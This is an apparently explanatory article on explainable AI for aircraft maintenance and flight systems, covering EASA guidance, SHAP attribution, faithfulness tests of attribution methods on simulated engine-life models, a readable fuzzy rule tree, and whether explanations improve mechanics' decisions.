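| Maintenance staff | Clear explanations that help them judge the diagnosis, with more detail on request | Which vane, on which part of the flight? |
| Pilots | Short explanations when time is critical, or explanations afterwards | Which vane has failed, and what should we do? |

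Users need explanations only from Level 1B upwards. EASA considers the existing rules for displays sufficient if a network only highlights odd readings, but if it ranks the likely faults, mechanics need some way to judge the ranking. EASA also wants the system to indicate its confidence in each output, and wants users trained to respond when confidence is low or the inputs leave the operational design domain.

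The time available to use an explanation differs greatly between maintenance and flight. *LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for diagnosing a light aircraft between flights at 30 to 60 minutes. On Qantas flight 72, the sidesticks could not affect the pitch for about 1.8 seconds, and no explanation would have helped during that time. In the first moments of a failure, a crew can use little more than a display that names the failed vane, as on the 737-10.

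Investigators may have months to find what caused a network's output. They can rerun the frozen network on the recorded inputs, changing one reading at a time. Recording 16 inputs 25 times a second takes only about 6 megabytes an hour.

EASA told Halldale that its 2025 proposal likewise asks for explanations that help users step in safely. In its September 2026 paper, EASA adds that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. EASA also asks developers, in the 2024 concept paper, to ensure that explanations are valid, but it gives no method or threshold for showing that they are.

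### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for an output. SHAP, one of the best known, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together.

Suppose a network predicts 80 flights left for an engine with typical readings, but 50 for an engine whose exhaust temperature, fuel flow and vibration are all high. To find out how much each reading contributed, a program runs the network on every mixture of this engine's readings and typical ones:

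| Readings taken from this engine | Predicted flights left |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Temperature | 68 |
| Fuel flow | 74 |
| Vibration | 80 |
| Temperature and fuel flow | 62 |
| Temperature and vibration | 56 |
| Fuel flow and vibration | 74 |
| All three | 50 |

The program then works out what happens as the readings change from typical to actual one at a time. Fuel flow always lowers the prediction by 6 flights. Vibration lowers it by 12 if the temperature is already high, and otherwise has no effect. Temperature lowers it by 24 if the vibration is already high, and otherwise by 12. Temperature changes before vibration in three of the six possible orders and after it in the other three, so the average effects are:

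- temperature: (12 + 24) / 2 = 18 flights
- fuel flow: 6 flights
- vibration: (0 + 12) / 2 = 6 flights

These add up to the full difference of 30 flights. In general, for n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when only those inputs have their actual values. A window of 21 sensors over 30 flights has 630 readings and about 10¹⁹⁰ such sets, so programs usually have to estimate the shares.

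Fuel flow and vibration both get a share of 6, so the shares don't show a mechanic that vibration matters only when the engine is also hot. The shares also add up even when the prediction is wrong. If the engine is healthy but its temperature probe is faulty, SHAP still attributes 18 flights to temperature. SHAP explains only the network's output, so the mechanic has to work out whether the engine or the probe is at fault.

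### Correlated sensors

Suppose two angle-of-attack vanes normally agree, both typically read 4°, and both now read 12°. A network outputs the left reading and ignores the right one. Its output has risen by 8°, and the credit depends on how SHAP fills in a reading that it treats as missing:

| Missing reading replaced by | Credit to left vane | Credit to right vane |
|---|---|---|
| Its typical value, 4° | 8° | 0° |
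| The value that the other vane implies, 12° | 4° | 4° |

Using typical values shows, correctly, that the network depends only on the left vane. But it requires running the network with one vane at 12° and the other at 4°, a combination that healthy aircraft rarely produce. A more complicated network may give strange answers for such inputs. Using implied values keeps the inputs realistic, but it gives half the credit to a vane that the network ignores.

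Suppose a second network outputs the average of the two vanes. Both networks give the same answers on healthy flights, so an accuracy test on those flights cannot distinguish them. If the left vane fails, however, the first network passes on the whole error and the second passes on only half. Attribution with typical values reveals this difference, which is useful to a developer.

### Does the explanation match the network?

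An explanation can match an engineer's expectations without describing how the network reached its answer. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026) describes a language model that classifies Airbus A320 landings and writes out its reasoning. For one hard landing, the model cited a late flare (raising the nose just before touchdown) and a rapid pitch correction, and the recorded flight data showed both. This is good evidence that the explanation describes the landing correctly, but it doesn't show that the model used those features to classify the landing, because the model could have reached its answer another way and then written the same text.

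A faithfulness test checks the explanation against the network itself. If an explanation identifies the readings that mattered most, changing those readings should change the output a lot. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, ran such tests on networks that predict the remaining life of NASA's simulated C-MAPSS engines from the last 30 flights. They compared three methods:

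- Integrated gradients moves the inputs in small steps from average values to the actual ones, and adds up how much each reading affects the output along the way.
- Occlusion replaces three consecutive readings from one sensor with the average, and records how far the predicted life falls.
- Attention uses weights that one type of network, the transformer, calculates internally to combine information from different flights.

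They ranked the readings by importance, replaced the top 20% with average values and measured how far the prediction moved. They also started with only average values and restored the top 20%. These are the results for 40 engines from the simplest data set:

| | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after removing the top 20% | 35.8 flights | 35.3 flights | 12.6 flights |
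| Gap left after restoring only the top 20% | 11.7 flights | 10.7 flights | 39.1 flights |
| Rank correlation after adding slight noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rank correlation between two trainings | 0.63 | 0.56 | – |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that engineers should use integrated gradients or occlusion, and should not use attention weights to name a sensor. They are clearly right about attention weights, which give every sensor on a flight the same importance. How much worse attention performs is less certain, because the attention results come from a transformer and the others from a different network. The test also favours occlusion and integrated gradients because it replaces readings with average values, which is what occlusion does and where integrated gradients starts. They give no figure for readings removed at random, so it is hard to say how good a change of 35 flights is.

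The last two rows of the table are more informative. Slight noise barely changed the ranking from each of the three methods, including the one that did badly in the removal tests, so stability is poor evidence of faithfulness. Retraining the same design from a different random start changed the rankings considerably. An airline that installed a retrained network could get much the same predictions, but with different sensors ranked as important. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the agreement between training runs alongside any map of important readings.

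They did not test SHAP, which would have needed too much computation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested it on 116 features inside a language model by changing each feature and measuring the effect. SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the actual effects, and it did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. The weights of a simple linear model did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. Results from a language model may not carry over to engines, but direction would be worth testing there too, because a mechanic needs to know whether a higher temperature makes the predicted life longer or shorter.

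Wei and colleagues apply four attribution methods to real maintenance data from light aircraft to show which of 15 sensors and which part of the flight led to a diagnosis. They argue that comparing several methods is safer than trusting one. Agreement between the methods would be somewhat reassuring, but three of the four rely on the network's gradients and could share a weakness. Their system also names the correct fault only 77% of the time, and the attribution methods still produce a map when the diagnosis is wrong.

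The highlighted sensors are described as suspected faulty sensors, which could mislead a mechanic. The 19 fault types include damaged seals and faulty baffles, the panels that direct cooling air round an engine. If a baffle fault makes an engine run hot, the highlighted temperature sensor is probably working correctly.

### A model built to be readable

Another approach is to build a model whose workings people can read. Brandl's eight-term formula for correcting the angle of attack was a simple example. Henry and colleagues built a larger one, a fuzzy rule tree that predicts an engine's remaining life and estimates the damage to each of its main components.

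In fuzzy logic, a reading can belong partly to two categories. One of the tree's rules applies when the temperature at the compressor outlet is high, the pressure in the bypass duct is low and the pressure at the combustor outlet is medium. It then sets the compressor's efficiency loss to −0.00186, where zero means healthy. If the temperature is 60% high and 40% medium, that rule gets a weight of 0.6 and the corresponding rule for medium temperature gets 0.4. The result is the weighted average

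y = Σ wᵣβᵣ

where βᵣ is the output of rule r and wᵣ is its weight. Because the weights add up to 1, the result can never be outside the range of the rules' own outputs.

The tree takes the average cruise readings of 13 sensors on each flight and works in four stages:

1. Ten small rule sets estimate the efficiency and airflow losses of the fan, two compressors and two turbines. Each uses three sensors and 27 rules.
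2. Fixed thresholds convert these losses into a damage score between 0 and 1 for each component, based on how they compare with those of other wearing engines.
3. Further rules combine the scores for the components on each of the engine's two shafts.
4. A final set of rules converts the two shaft scores into remaining flights.

The tree needs only 411 rules, whereas a single set of rules covering all 13 sensors would need 1,594,323. Training to predict remaining life changes only 63 of the tree's 333 adjustable numbers, because Henry and colleagues first fit the ten loss estimates to the simulator's true values and then freeze them. Otherwise, training could turn a number labelled "compressor efficiency" into whatever improved the prediction.

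This protection somewhat reduces accuracy. When training could also adjust the damage scores, the error on engines with several worn components fell from 8.1 to 6.8 flights, but the scores no longer reliably described the components.

In the final test, the tree's error was 8.4 flights for engines with several worn components and 11.5 for all engines. The most comparable of the larger networks listed in the paper has 10,631 adjustable numbers and an error of 8.2, so the tree's error on all engines was about 40% higher. The true gap may be larger, because Henry and colleagues cap the remaining life, which makes errors look smaller. They did not rerun any of the other models on their own data.

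To find out which components the tree can diagnose, they tried all 286 combinations of three sensors for each of the ten losses. A combination had to follow the true loss and also respond much less when only components on the other shaft were wearing. For compressor efficiency, the best combination's average response to wear on the other shaft was about a quarter of its response to the compressor's own wear. The results were:

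| Component | Efficiency loss | Airflow loss |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure compressor | Clear pass | Clear pass |
| Low-pressure turbine | Clear pass | Marginal |
| High-pressure turbine | Marginal | Marginal |
| Low-pressure compressor | Fail | Fail |
| Fan | Fail | Fail |

The passes are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the best of 286 combinations. The failures are more convincing because even the best combination failed. Henry and colleagues did not test whether the tree can distinguish between two components on the same shaft, so it may confuse the high-pressure compressor with the high-pressure turbine.

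### Why the fan failure was visible

The tree did worst on the withheld engines in which only the fan wore out, where its error was 19.59 flights and its predictions were too optimistic. It usually put the flights in the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but that is not enough for deciding when to remove an engine, because the predicted life fell too little.

A possible cause is the engine's controller, which holds the fan speed steady in cruise. It compensates for wear by adjusting the fuel flow, and other faults also change the fuel flow and temperatures. Henry and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their data but did not test it.

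An ordinary network would have given only the optimistic prediction. In the tree, engineers can see that the damage score rose partway, then levelled off while the engine kept wearing out. Henry and colleagues suggest treating a score that levels off as a warning that the prediction is unreliable.

But they knew how long each simulated engine had left. On a real aircraft, a damage score could also level off because wear has slowed or a mechanic has repaired the part, and they did not test whether the pattern distinguishes these cases. The sensor search gives a more useful warning because it shows before the engine enters service that the tree cannot measure fan damage.

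This benefit comes from giving each intermediate number a fixed meaning and testing it separately, so fuzzy rules may not be necessary. Developers could replace each of the ten rule sets with a small network, train it on the same true losses and freeze it. They would lose the readable rules but could still check each part's output.

The rules are also harder to follow in practice than in the examples. Each reading can belong to two categories, so up to eight rules can apply at once in each of the ten sets. A mechanic might have to consider 80 rules before reaching the damage scores.

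Henry and colleagues point out that a verifier could analyse the tree exactly, checking, for example, that the predicted life never rises when a damage score rises. They did not run one, so these properties remain unproved for the trained tree. Even a proof would not have solved the fan problem, because the fan's damage score did not reach 1, the level at which any damage score sets the remaining life to zero.

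### Do explanations improve decisions?

Direct evidence from pilots and maintenance staff is scarce. Nguyen and colleagues recommend what a reliability engineer should put in a report, but they base this on tests of networks, not engineers. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate maintenance decisions or time savings.

EASA has warned that people may trust a system too much or too little. Its concept paper discusses this through reasoning rather than experiments, and lists explanations among many influences on trust, along with experience, training and the system's past reliability. An explanation that reveals a malfunction should lower the user's trust in the system, so higher trust is a poor measure of an explanation's success.

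A useful experiment would measure decisions on right and wrong diagnoses separately. Suppose mechanics receive 100 diagnoses, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, with these invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions in total | 76 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

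The explanations increase the number of correct decisions, but they also double the number of wrong diagnoses that mechanics accept. If the network labels a failing part healthy in some of those cases, the explanations have made the aircraft less safe. A study that reported only total accuracy or how much mechanics liked the explanations would not show this increase in accepted errors. An experiment with pilots would also need to measure how long they spend reading the explanations.

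### Is explanation necessary for assurance?

The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must be able to understand and track a system's inputs, processing and decisions, and that interpretability is essential throughout the system's life. *Explainable AI* (2026) suggests that explainability could become a route to certification, much like structural inspection. Attribution could show whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on accidental patterns in its data.

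Attribution has an advantage over testing alone because it might show, for example, that a network recognises a noisy data-processing unit instead of a worn bearing. Tests on the same helicopters would miss this. But each attribution describes only one output, so a hundred sensible ones do not rule out a bad answer on another input.

The comparison with structural inspection also assumes that the method's ability to find defects is known. Inspectors can test a method on parts with known cracks. Researchers could test attribution similarly by training networks on data with deliberate shortcuts and counting how many engineers find using it. Without such figures, finding no shortcut through attribution is weak evidence that a network has none.

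The opposing position is that measured performance and containment by a simple monitor, as AVSI suggested, matter more than explanation. This is the stronger argument for a value used to control the aircraft, because the monitor can act before anyone could read an explanation. EASA's concept paper also treats learning assurance as a prerequisite, and says explainability is impractical without confidence in the system's performance.

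Henry and colleagues' fan result supports this order of priority. Their tree is far more readable than a deep network, but it still gave optimistic predictions for failing engines. Testing on a withheld fault showed how large the error was, and the readable structure then helped explain it. Developers can use that explanation to see that they should add a measurement that responds to fan wear. More training on the same cruise averages might not help.

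Containment has limits too, especially in ground maintenance. If the system predicts many remaining flights for an engine whose fan is failing, a plausibility check would not reject the prediction, because it is an ordinary one. A mechanic is also unlikely to ask for an explanation when the system reports nothing wrong, so the scheduled fan inspection remains the safeguard.
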